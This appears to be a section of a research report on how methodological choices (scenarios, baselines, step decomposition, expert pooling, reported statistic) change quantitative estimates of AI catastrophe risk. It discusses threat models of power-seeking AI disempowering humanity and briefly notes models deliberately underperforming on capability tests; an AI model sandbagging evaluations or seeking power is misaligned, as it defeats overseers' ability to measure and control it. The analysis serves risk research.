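A worked example can start from Righetti's 1.0%. Suppose an analyst is estimating the annual probability of a biological catastrophe with AI present and can choose among three sets of scenarios.

She can report the lone-actor scenario by itself, at 1.0%. Critics can then check the reason for every number. But a reader who takes 1.0% for the whole biological risk will be misled, and even if she labels the figure accurately, a press release may repeat it without the label.

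Her second option is to add other scenarios. Suppose she adds two, say an attack by a larger group and an accidental release, and gives each an invented probability of 1.0%, the same as the first. If the three are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99³ = 2.97%, about three times the probability for one scenario. If the same conditions tend to produce all three catastrophes, the probability of at least one is lower, because they will more often happen in the same year. In both cases, total expected deaths are the sum of the expected deaths from each scenario, provided the scenarios don't overlap.

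The factor also depends on which quantity the analyst reports. In Righetti's variant of his own scenario, AI also helps to identify dangerous new viruses. The annual probability of an epidemic rises only modestly, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 because he assumes that the epidemics would be deadlier. Including the variant therefore hardly matters if the limit is on probability, but it raises the estimate nearly fourfold if the limit is on expected deaths.

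The third option is to add up the scenario estimates and include an allowance for whatever the list leaves out. The argument for this is the same as for a leak term above zero, but the size of the allowance is hard to set. Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has yet imagined. Where there are records, as with ordinary cybercrime, an analyst could check what share of past damage her scenarios would have covered and divide her total by that share (by 0.6 if they covered 60%). For catastrophes people have only imagined, she could at least ask experts for rough estimates of the scenarios she did not model in full. Neither method covers events nobody has imagined, so that part of the allowance is a guess.

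Because the allowance is a guess, a developer can set it near zero and a critic can set it high enough to push the estimate over any limit. An allowance as large as the modelled total would turn the factor of three into a factor of six. The worked example keeps the factor of three because no evidence establishes the size of the allowance, but an analyst who uses the estimate to show that a risk is low should include at least one specification with a substantial allowance.

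### Three baselines for one risk

This example keeps the single scenario and changes the comparison. Righetti describes his baseline as the risk "today", when some potential attackers already had chatbots, but the example treats it as the risk in a world without AI. It also makes the invented assumption that rival models have already raised the risk to 0.9%.

| What the analyst reports | Calculation | Annual probability |
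|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Risk above a world without AI | 1.0% − 0.15% | 0.85% |
| Risk above models already on the market | 1.0% − 0.9% | 0.1% |

The choice of baseline alone changes the estimate by a factor of ten, even though everyone agrees on what attackers would do. Strictly, the three figures measure different things, so they belong on one curve only if the aim is to show how much freedom a developer has to choose among them.

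**Absolute risk** is the risk the public is exposed to, and other industries tend to express their limits this way. Murray and colleagues recount that American aviation rules require failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Regulators don't subtract the risk of flying in a competitor's aircraft. Absolute risk also doesn't require the analyst to describe a counterfactual world. However, it includes risk that the developer did nothing to create. Under an absolute limit of 0.1%, even a developer with a harmless model would fail, since the baseline is already 0.15%.

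**Risk above a world without AI** is the risk that AI has added, regardless of who built it. SaferAI uses this comparison, taking "without AI" to mean that attackers have either no AI or AI too weak to solve even the easiest of the test tasks. Its analysts rely on statistics from the two or three years before attackers widely adopted AI. Jackson and colleagues warn that such data will become harder to find as AI spreads into attacks in ways that nobody records. Eventually the only way to measure the difference may be to recruit participants and give AI to only some of them. For loss of control, the marginal risk equals the absolute risk, because an AI system can't escape control in a world without AI.

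This baseline also assigns the same increase to every developer. If nine companies each report 0.85%, adding up their reports counts that increase nine times.

**Risk above models already on the market** fits the decision a developer faces. If attackers can get nearly the same help elsewhere, holding back a new model prevents little harm and withholds its benefits. This seems right for a single release, but small increases can add up across releases. If nine companies release models one after another and each adds slightly less than 0.1 percentage points, the risk climbs from 0.15% to 1.0%, yet every company can truthfully report a marginal risk below 0.1 percentage points. Because the baseline rises with each release, no report shows the whole increase.

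It is also the hardest of the three to estimate, because it is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. If rival models had raised the risk to 0.8% instead of 0.9%, the marginal risk would double. Some of the uncertainty cancels because it multiplies both numbers equally, as with the chance that an attack starts an epidemic. The remaining uncertainty is whether the new model raises the risk by a ninth over its rivals. SaferAI's five or so levels of task difficulty are surely too coarse to separate two such similar models.

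Assumptions about safeguards can also shrink the estimate of marginal risk. SaferAI's estimates assume that attackers have full access to a model's dangerous abilities, because people still find ways around the protections on frontier models. A developer could instead get a marginal risk of zero by assuming that its own safeguards hold and its rivals' fail. An analyst who credits safeguards has to apply the same standard of evidence to the developer's safeguards and to its rivals'.

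Subtraction can also magnify disagreement between experts. Righetti's six subject experts, taken without the superforecasters, gave a median of 5,000 expected deaths a year for the baseline and 7,000 with AI. Their figure for absolute risk is half of Righetti's 14,000. The gap between their two medians, however, is 2,000 deaths, a sixth of the 12,000 that he attributes to AI. (The difference between two medians is only a rough guide to what the experts would say about the difference itself.)

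### What developers compare their models with

Murray and colleagues point out that frontier developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, not for the resulting risk. Jackson and colleagues find these thresholds largely qualitative, with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" that lack a number. Uplift has to be measured against a baseline, and some frameworks specify one. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the threshold at meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. That baseline is close to a world without AI, and because the date is fixed, it doesn't rise with each new release. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) sets the threshold at uplift beyond publicly available research and existing tools, a baseline that could come to include rival models.

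Developers' tests also imply a baseline. Righetti writes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have tested whether their models help people with virology tasks more than existing tools such as the internet do. This baseline is also close to a world without AI, though less so each year, because web searches now often return AI-written answers.

The choice of baseline would matter to anyone trying to quantify such a framework. OpenAI's 2025 framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Righetti judges that his scenario meets this description, with 12,000 additional expected deaths and about $100 billion in damage a year. Compared with the invented rival models, the same scenario adds about 1,300 expected deaths and $12 billion in damage, both arguably below the framework's thresholds.

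## Choices of how to break the risk into steps

In practice, how an analyst breaks a risk into steps affects the total a good deal. Experts answer differently when the question is divided differently, and analysts leave things out and treat related steps as independent to keep the arithmetic simple. As a result, two people with the same view of attackers can publish totals that differ by a factor of five or more. If an analyst's probabilities were consistent with one another, an attack would have the same estimated chance of success whether she described it in two steps or twenty.

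### Required steps and alternative routes

Most decompositions rest on two rules. If an attack needs every one of k steps, the steps form an AND gate:

**P(all steps succeed) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ**

If any one of m alternative routes is enough, the routes form an OR gate:

**P(at least one route succeeds) = 1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₘ)**

For example, an attacker must get into a network AND run malicious code there, but can get in by deceiving an employee OR by exploiting a software flaw. If each way in has a 10% chance of working, the OR formula gives a 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% chance of getting in.

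*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the AND formula doesn't require the steps to be independent. Each p just has to be the probability of that step given success in all the earlier ones. The OR formula, in the form above, assumes that the routes are independent.

Murray and colleagues add a CHOICE gate for cases where taking one route rules out the others. For example, someone stealing data can hide it in ordinary internet traffic or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but trying both risks exposure. The gate averages the routes' chances of success, weighted by how often attackers choose each one. If five routes each have a 10% chance of success, judging that attackers can try only one of them lowers the estimate from 41% (with an OR gate) to 10% (with a CHOICE gate).

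### Steps that share a cause

Suppose an attack has five steps and an expert gives each a probability of 0.3. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds with probability 0.3⁵ = 0.00243, or about 1 in 400.

Now suppose the expert says 0.3 because she doesn't know how good the defenders are. In half of the possible worlds they are weak and every step has probability 0.5. In the other half they are strong and every step has probability 0.1. Each step still averages 0.3, but the probability that the attack succeeds is

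**½ × 0.5⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ = 0.0156**

This is 6.4 times higher, and almost all of it comes from the worlds with weak defenders.

An attacker who gets through the first step has probably met weak defenders, so the second step should look easier. Answers that allowed for this would be 0.3, 0.43, 0.48, 0.50 and 0.50, which multiply to 0.0156. The error therefore comes from using 0.3 for all five steps, not from the AND formula itself.

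The error from assuming independence grows quickly with the number of steps. In the same two worlds, the total is too low by a factor of 1.4 with two steps and by a factor of 83 with ten.

When routes are alternatives, a shared cause lowers the total probability, as it did for the three biological scenarios. Five independent routes at 0.3 each give an 83% chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 69% in the two-world version. Here the error from assuming independence can never exceed a factor equal to the number of routes.

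Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, which they call "rarely justified". For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. But estimating these correlations takes a lot of work, because five parameters form 10 pairs and ten parameters form 45. Each correlation also adds another uncertain number to the model, and Jackson and colleagues warn that this added uncertainty can defeat the purpose of including correlations.

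### SaferAI's simplifications

Murray and colleagues use conditional probabilities, as the AND formula requires. They also fix the type of attacker and the ability of the AI model before asking for estimates, which removes two large shared causes. Several simplifications remain, and they don't all push the estimate in the same direction.

Treating alternative routes as independent probably raises the risk estimate, because an attacker who is unusually skilled for his type is more likely to succeed by any route. Murray and colleagues describe ways to model dependence between routes but left them out of their cyber models for simplicity. However, they calculate a step shared by two routes only once, so the remaining error is probably modest.

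Setting the leak term to zero lowers the estimate, sometimes by a lot. In the five-step example with independent steps, a 1% chance of success by an unlisted route would raise the total from 0.00243 to 0.0124, about fivefold. The same 1% would hardly change an estimate of 40%. Leak terms therefore matter most for very low estimates, which are the ones a developer would cite as evidence of safety.

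Murray and colleagues also don't link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although they say there could be more attempts when success is likelier. Leaving this out probably lowers the estimate. In the power-grid example, suppose attackers make 30 attempts a year in worlds where 5 in 1,000 succeed, and 10 attempts in worlds where 1 in 1,000 succeed. If both kinds of world are equally likely, the averages are still 20 attempts and 3 in 1,000, and multiplying them gives 0.06 successful attacks a year. The correct figure is 0.08, a third higher. More attempts might instead go with a lower chance of success, if easier attacks draw in less skilled attackers who fail more often.

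Tests that understate an AI model's ability are another shared cause, and one that could outweigh all of these. The estimates assume the test results are accurate, so if the testers failed to draw out the model's ability or the model deliberately underperformed, every step of every scenario looks too hard. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of this error would dominate every other parameter if a risk model included it.

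### How the number of steps affects the answers

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the best-known stepwise estimate of existential risk. It concerns AI systems that make plans, understand how power would help them carry out those plans, and outperform people at important tasks such as science or hacking. The paper assigns each premise a probability, assuming the earlier premises are true.

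| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than ones that wouldn't, and still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
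| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% |

The product is about 5%. It ranges from about 1% with optimistic inputs to about 40% with pessimistic ones. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

He worries that the result may depend on how many premises he chose. People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case every extra premise lowers the total. Someone who never goes above 90% would give ten near-certain steps a joint probability of 35%. A similar reluctance to give very low probabilities raises the total when the items are alternative routes. Someone who never goes below 1% would give twenty independent, far-fetched routes an 18% chance that at least one works.

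As a check, Carlsmith cut his argument from six premises to three, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps doesn't matter, because he deliberately made the two versions consistent and was used to thinking in terms of six premises. A proper test would give each version to a different group of people. Short arguments can also hide how many things must happen for the conclusion to be true.

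Open Philanthropy also asked other AI safety researchers for their own probabilities on Carlsmith's premises. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which turns the argument into interactive software, reports that the resulting totals varied widely and had a median of 9.15%. A few of the researchers have no total because they were reluctant to accept the decomposition. The median therefore seems to leave out the people who objected most to the structure, and a multiverse analysis that varied only the probabilities would leave them out too.

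### Steps to catastrophe or failed routes to survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite end and list four ways in which humanity could survive:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
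- People can reliably detect and disable the systems that do have destructive goals.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. The probability of destruction is therefore the product of the four probabilities of failure, each conditional on the earlier stories having failed.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne illustrate the method with imagined people. A moderate optimist, who gives each story a 50% chance, gets a 6.25% probability of destruction. A strong optimist, who gives each story 90%, gets 0.01%, and a pessimist, who gives each 10%, gets 66%. The pessimist thinks each story is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, which makes the pessimist's probability of destruction 6,561 times as high.

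Carlsmith also multiplies, but an incomplete list biases his result in the other direction. A catastrophe follows if all six of his premises are true, but it could also happen if one is false, for example if somebody builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. The product omits such cases, so it is too low. Carlsmith calls it a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for the missing cases, an adjustment he describes as "especially unprincipled".

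*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* states the same correction in general form. An estimate based on one specified catastrophe needs a second term for existential outcomes that occur without it, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power. An analyst may omit that term only by explicitly assuming its probability is zero.

A risk estimate based on a list of survival stories errs on the high side because it counts every future in which all four stories fail as destruction, though humanity might still survive in a fifth way. In the commentary *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung gives the example of a world with many extremely powerful AI systems, some or all of which have goals that conflict with ours. No single system can take over because the others would stop it, and humanity survives without overseeing any of them.

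Dung argues that adding a catch-all story called "other" makes the list complete only nominally, because nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios they haven't thought of. A leak term has the same weakness. Dung suggests using both methods, taking a lower bound from the steps to catastrophe and an upper bound from the failed survival stories. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

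In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues agree that their figure is in principle an upper bound, and are willing to add Dung's example as a fifth story. If that story had a 20% chance, it would lower the moderate optimist's 6.25% to 5%. But they doubt that their method overestimates the risk by much. They compare it to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. They think it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason that wasn't on the list. This comparison is too generous to their method, because nobody has the experience of civilisations living alongside extremely powerful AI that people have of friends missing parties.

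Dung's two bounds also hold only if the probabilities for the listed items are right and both estimates are of the same quantity. Carlsmith's estimate covers the period to 2070, whereas Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years. The true risk therefore need not lie between Carlsmith's 5% and the moderate optimist's 6.25%.

### Letting the order of events vary

Carlsmith's calculation includes no dates except its 2070 deadline, so it can't show which of two developments would come first. One entrant in an Open Philanthropy essay contest rebuilt it to model which of three outcomes happens first: AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe, researchers find a way to make AI completely safe, or an unrelated disaster such as a pandemic occurs. The entrant surveyed people concerned with AI risk about probabilities and dates, then ran the model thousands of times, keeping the probabilities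 at their averages and varying the dates using the survey answers.

The risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. The median answers put a catastrophe in the mid-2050s and a solution in 2060, so in a model that uses only the medians, the solution always arrives slightly too late. The race also includes the answers of the about 20% of respondents who expected the solution to come first.

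The exact size of the drop deserves little weight because the entrant admits to errors in the survey's design, the model assumes that a single discovery removes the risk completely, and some of the missing probability moved to other disasters. Still, this is a rare case where someone changed the structure while holding the step probabilities fixed. The effect is a factor of about 1.5, which is small compared with the factor of 6.4 in the example of dependent steps.

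Models of individual attacks have a similar gap. Jackson and colleagues note that most describe one likely sequence against fixed defences, although real attackers and defenders respond to each other over hours, days or weeks. Retries alone can greatly increase the estimated risk. If an attacker can try each of the five steps twice, with an independent 0.3 chance each time, each step has probability 0.51 and the whole attack has probability 0.0345, which is 14 times the original 0.00243. An expert who says "0.3" may or may not have included retries, so the analyst has to specify in the question whether to include them.

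### Fine and coarse models

Murray and colleagues give several reasons to split a step into smaller ones. Experts find narrow questions easier than ones that combine many factors. A detailed model also shows which step is the bottleneck, and so where better defences would help most. Benchmarks mostly test narrow abilities, so they are easier to match to narrow steps.

Experts at the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues also saw a case for detail, since a detailed model can in theory represent dependencies that a coarse one misses. But they were sceptical that the available data justify it. When evidence is sparse or biased, a detailed model can look precise even though its result depends heavily on poorly supported assumptions. A simpler model may be more stable and easier to interpret.

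Murray and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. An expert who estimates whether a state could break into a network draws on what she knows about past break-ins, including methods she might not think to list. Once the analyst splits the question into particular methods, the estimate leaves out the unlisted ones. Experts may also imagine different methods when they estimate different steps, in which case the combined figure doesn't describe a coherent attack.

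Their rules for building a model guard against some of this. They leave out steps that would help an attacker but aren't essential, because each one would needlessly multiply the total by a number below one. They avoid steps that would fail for the same reason as an earlier step, because that would count one obstacle twice. They don't split a step when data exist on its overall outcome but not on its parts.

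Coarse models seem better for estimating the total risk of a catastrophe. There is hardly any data on the individual steps, and the typical errors in modeling a long chain of steps that must all happen (missing other routes, ignoring shared causes, and being reluctant to give high probabilities) make the estimate too low. A fine-grained model is still better for deciding which step to defend.

A multiverse can include both fine and coarse models. Analysts can test a leak term or a shared cause with the experts' existing answers, but comparing a fine model with a coarse one requires new questions. Preferably, separate groups would answer for each model, because an expert who has just estimated five steps may give an overall estimate that matches the product of those five.

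## Choices of experts, pooling rule and reported statistic

After settling the scenarios, the baseline and the steps, an analyst still has to decide which experts to ask for numbers, how to combine their answers, and which summary of the result to publish. Each of these choices can change a catastrophe estimate by roughly a factor of ten, even if nobody changes their mind about how the catastrophe would happen.

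### Human and simulated experts on the same attack

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for its study, and nine accepted. The workload probably discouraged some of the others. For a single scenario, each expert had to make up to 50 estimates (ten factors at five levels of AI ability), give a written reason for each, and then complete a second round. The nine therefore covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the estimates of AI's effect come from the five experts simulated with the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

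*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* compares a panel of simulated experts with a panel of human experts on the ransomware scenario. For the probability of completing a step, the simulated experts' estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, their estimates were up to 70% lower. Multiplying these quantities widens the gap. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were all 70% lower, the total would be 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the human figure. In the study, the two panels' estimates of the rise in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

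Nobody can check which panel was closer to the truth, because no data link benchmark scores to success in real attacks. Both panels made visible mistakes. The simulated experts sometimes estimated that an AI able to do a harder task would help attackers less, although their instructions said that it could do all the easier tasks too. One human expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without looking at it, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability.

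The simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the humans did, possibly because five roles played by one model are not five independent opinions. SaferAI's analysts accept that the simulated panel may systematically underestimate total risk, which matters for the eight scenarios that no human panel estimated. A developer could justify using simulated experts because they are cheaper, and also get a lower risk estimate.

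### Whom to ask about epidemics

Human panels also differ from one another. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* compares two groups in a 2022 forecasting tournament. Their medians were close for a catastrophe from a natural pathogen, a danger with a long historical record, at 1% for superforecasters and 0.85% for biorisk experts. For human extinction from an engineered pathogen, which has no such record, the medians were 0.01% for superforecasters and 1% for experts, a hundredfold gap. Selecting people by their opinion of AI can produce an even larger gap, as with the sceptical and concerned forecasters whose estimates of AI risk differed 250-fold.

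In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. The generalists gave similar answers. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median was 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if AI models had safeguards and companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders.

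OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, but most participants had expected AI to do so only after 2030. The same panel therefore gives an analyst two estimates that differ by a factor of five, and the lower one is lower partly because participants underestimated how fast AI was improving. An analyst who asks for conditional estimates can correct for that mistake later without going back to the experts.

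In a 2026 follow-up, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people how likely it was that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

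The same 77 people also forecast the results of an experiment, so researchers could check their forecasts. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models from mid-2025. The forecasters predicted how many in each group would complete all three core tasks.

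| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

An analyst who had asked only virologists would have overestimated the second group's success nearly eightfold, compared with threefold for an analyst who had asked only superforecasters. The groups are small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant at the usual threshold. One trial is also weak evidence that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of the subject.

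A pooling rule could reasonably give more weight to the people who forecast the trial best. Parry and colleagues looked at the 15 most accurate, ten of them superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median for the outbreak was 0.18% instead of 0.3%, with quartiles of 0.01% and 0.725%. The upper quartile was more than 70 times the lower, so people who are good at predicting what novices can do in a laboratory can evidently still disagree widely about how often somebody will cause an epidemic.

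Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the results and seeing each other's forecasts. On the outbreak, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of answers narrowed considerably. Parry and colleagues correctly describe this as growing consensus, but people who have seen each other's forecasts may converge without becoming more accurate. An analyst who pools the second round will report much less disagreement than one who pools the first.

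### Three ways to average five answers

Suppose five experts put the annual probability of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median, or middle answer, is 0.3%. The arithmetic mean is the sum divided by five, or 2.28%. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product:

**(0.0001 × 0.001 × 0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1)^(1/5) = 0.0031, or 0.31%**

The choice of pooling rule alone therefore changes the pooled estimate by a factor of 7.6. The rules also differ in how the estimate changes when one expert takes a more extreme view.

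| | Median | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five answers as given | 0.3% | 0.31% | 2.28% |
| Lowest answer falls from 0.01% to 0.0001% | 0.3% | 0.12% | 2.28% |
| Highest answer rises from 10% to 50% | 0.3% | 0.43% | 10.28% |

The median is useful because one person who misreads the question can't move it, but this also means that one person who knows something the others don't can't move it either. It is also unstable when a panel splits into two camps, because a few people changing sides can move it from one camp's answer to the other's. Righetti describes such a split among experts and superforecasters who were asked whether any known virus design could credibly start an epidemic. Some participants seem to have misunderstood the question, and he gave the survey little weight.

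The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one of the five experts is right and the analyst has no idea which. Each answer then has a one-in-five chance of being the true probability, and the overall probability is the average. SaferAI follows the same principle when it picks one expert at random for each draw. But nearly 90% of the 2.28% mean comes from the expert who said 10%, so the pooled estimate is unreliable if that expert was careless.

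The geometric mean treats the step from 0.01% to 0.1% as equal to the step from 1% to 10%, which fits the way people argue about rare events. But it gives inconsistent results when some probabilities are large. If one expert says 1% and another says 99%, the geometric mean is 9.9% for a catastrophe and also 9.9% for no catastrophe, though the two should add up to 100%. The usual solution is to take the geometric mean of the *odds*, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For these two experts, that gives 50%. For the five experts above, it gives 0.32%, so the correction hardly matters when the probabilities are small. Both versions fail if any expert answers zero, because the result is then zero whatever the other experts say.

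Jaime Sevilla, who studies forecasting, recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default, partly because it did better than the median and the arithmetic mean in the two large comparisons he knew of. Such comparisons need questions with known answers, so they are weak evidence about how to pool estimates for catastrophes with a probability of one in a thousand. When the estimates come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions, Sevilla instead recommends the arithmetic mean of the probabilities.

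Much of the disagreement about AI catastrophes seems to fall under that exception. For example, one expert thinks that attackers lack only knowledge, another that they lack practical skills that no chatbot can teach, and the truth is unlikely to be halfway between. That favours the arithmetic mean for estimates that someone will compare with a risk limit, but not strongly enough to exclude the other rules from a multiverse.

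An analyst could also give more weight to experts who are more certain. SaferAI's analysts tested whether the human experts' stated certainty was informative by checking whether each expert gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they might if they took disagreement seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. A narrow range can apparently reflect either knowledge or temperament, depending on the expert, so weighting by confidence would be hard to justify here.

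### Pooling before or after multiplying the steps

When a risk has several steps, the analyst can pool the experts' answers to each step and multiply the results, or multiply each expert's own answers and then pool the products. The order of these operations can affect the final estimate as much as the choice of pooling rule.

Take an attack with five steps. One expert gives every step a probability of 0.5, and the other gives every step 0.1.

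| | Pool each step, then multiply | Multiply, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.3⁵ = 0.24% | (0.5⁵ + 0.1⁵)/2 = 1.56% |
| Geometric mean | 0.056% | 0.056% |

The arithmetic results differ by a factor of 6.4, as in the earlier example with weak and strong defenders, because the calculation is the same. An expert's general optimism or pessimism affects all of her answers. Averaging each step separately discards the resulting correlation and creates a composite expert who is moderate about everything. The geometric mean of probabilities is the same in either order, but it gives the lowest result, 1/28 of the highest.

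Multiplying each expert's step probabilities together before pooling across experts is usually better, and SaferAI's simulation does this. Each probability assumes success in the earlier steps, which two experts may picture quite differently. Multiplying first combines only probabilities that rest on the same expert's view of the attack. Pooling first makes sense mainly when different specialists estimate different steps, because then no one has a total to pool.

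### How one survey gave both 1.6% and 18.7%

In 2022, an entrant in an essay contest held by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, applied these choices to a survey about AI catastrophe, defined as an out-of-control AI system permanently disempowering humanity. He asked 42 people from online communities concerned with AI risk to assign probabilities to an adapted version of Carlsmith's premises, assuming that somebody builds the relevant AI systems.

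Pooling the answers to each premise and multiplying the results gives 18.7%. The essayist argued that this leaves out uncertainty about the premises, and instead used a method from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's work on why nobody has detected alien civilisations. It takes one random respondent's answer to the first premise, another's answer to the second, and so on, and multiplies them. The essayist repeated this 5,000 times, and about half of the resulting synthetic forecasts gave a risk below 3%.

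Low and high answers don't cancel out in a product. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even a sixth answer of 100% leaves the total at 1.3%. With six premises, there are six chances to draw a low answer. The essayist summarised the 5,000 forecasts by their geometric mean of odds, which was 1.6%, and concluded that most people concerned with AI risk were overestimating it by almost a factor of ten.

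Several readers objected to the summary, and he calculated some of the alternatives for them. Together they make a small multiverse from one set of answers:

| How to combine the 42 respondents' answers | Risk |
|---|---|
| Pool each premise by geometric mean of odds, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each respondent's own answers, then take the arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Mix respondents at random, then take the arithmetic mean | 9.65% |
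| Multiply each respondent's own answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Mix respondents at random, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

The highest figure is almost 12 times the lowest. One objection was that the 1.6% contradicts the distribution it summarises. If the 5,000 forecasts represent worlds we might be living in, 7.6% of those worlds have a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone add at least 0.076 × 0.35 = 2.7% to the overall probability, so it can't be 1.6%.

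Another reader made the same point with a bet. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to have a 1% or a 49% chance of winning, and it pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. The overall chance of winning is 25%, and the average profit is $5. Pooling the two chances with the geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, so anyone who relied on that figure would turn down a good bet.

The essayist replied that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean, and that any single number leaves out what matters. He gave the example of a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. If the owner learns that the chance is 50% when one particular electrician did the wiring and 1% otherwise, the owner should find out who did the wiring. Similarly, the essayist wanted funders to find out whether AI is very dangerous or fairly safe, instead of preparing for an average risk.

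This is good advice about research, but it doesn't justify the 1.6%. A regulator who has to compare a probability with a limit today can't wait for the research. One of the critics suggested using the geometric mean to pool several people's answers to the same question, and the arithmetic mean to average over the possible worlds that result. That seems reasonable.

A second group of objections concerned combining answers from different respondents. If one person gives 10% for all six premises and another gives 99%, their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%. Mixing their answers at random mostly produces forecasts that match neither person's view. The essayist called this the strongest argument against his method. He replied that answers to different premises were only modestly correlated in his survey, and that keeping each person's answers together raises the geometric mean only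 from 1.6% to 2.3%. But it raises the arithmetic mean from 9.65% to 17.3%.

The low figure also depends heavily on a few extreme answers. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each premise, as a reader suggested, raised the geometric mean of odds to about 7%. The essayist agreed that this was an important limitation he had overlooked. He also confirmed that nearly all the respondents had put the overall risk above 1.6%. He believed they were all making the same mistake about multiplication. He may be right, but when a pooled figure is below almost everyone's own answer, the analysis should at least explain which pooling choices made it so low.

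### Median, mean or upper percentile

Even one expert's view can yield several different numbers. People who give a "best guess" tend to report the most likely value, which is lower than the average if things could turn out much worse than expected but only slightly better. SaferAI corrects for this in its estimates of quantities with the formula

**mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6**

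where the lowest and highest values are limits fitted to the expert's range. With limits of 10 and 100 attackers and a most likely value of 20, the mean is about 32. If three independent quantities all had this shape, multiplying the best guesses would give only a quarter of the total that the means give.

The same thing happens to the final result. Many risk distributions are roughly *lognormal*, which means bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. For those, the gap between the median and the mean depends only on the width of the range:

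**mean / median = exp(σ²/2), where σ = ln(95th percentile / 5th percentile) / 3.29**

| 95th percentile compared with 5th | Mean compared with median | 95th percentile compared with median |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.3 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 2.7 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.1 times | 32 times |

Righetti found that his reviewers' uncertainty grew as the calculation progressed. Their typical range covered about one order of magnitude for the number of people able to make a virus, two for the probability of an epidemic and three for expected deaths. The choice of statistic therefore matters most for the final quantity, which is often the one that a limit on harm applies to.

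His own baseline shows the effect. The 95th percentile for the probability of an epidemic is about nine times the median. The median for expected deaths is 2,000 a year, with a range from 146 to 35,000. If that distribution is close to lognormal, its mean is about four times the median, or 8,000 deaths a year. A developer could report either the median or the mean as the expected harm, although only the mean is strictly an expected value.

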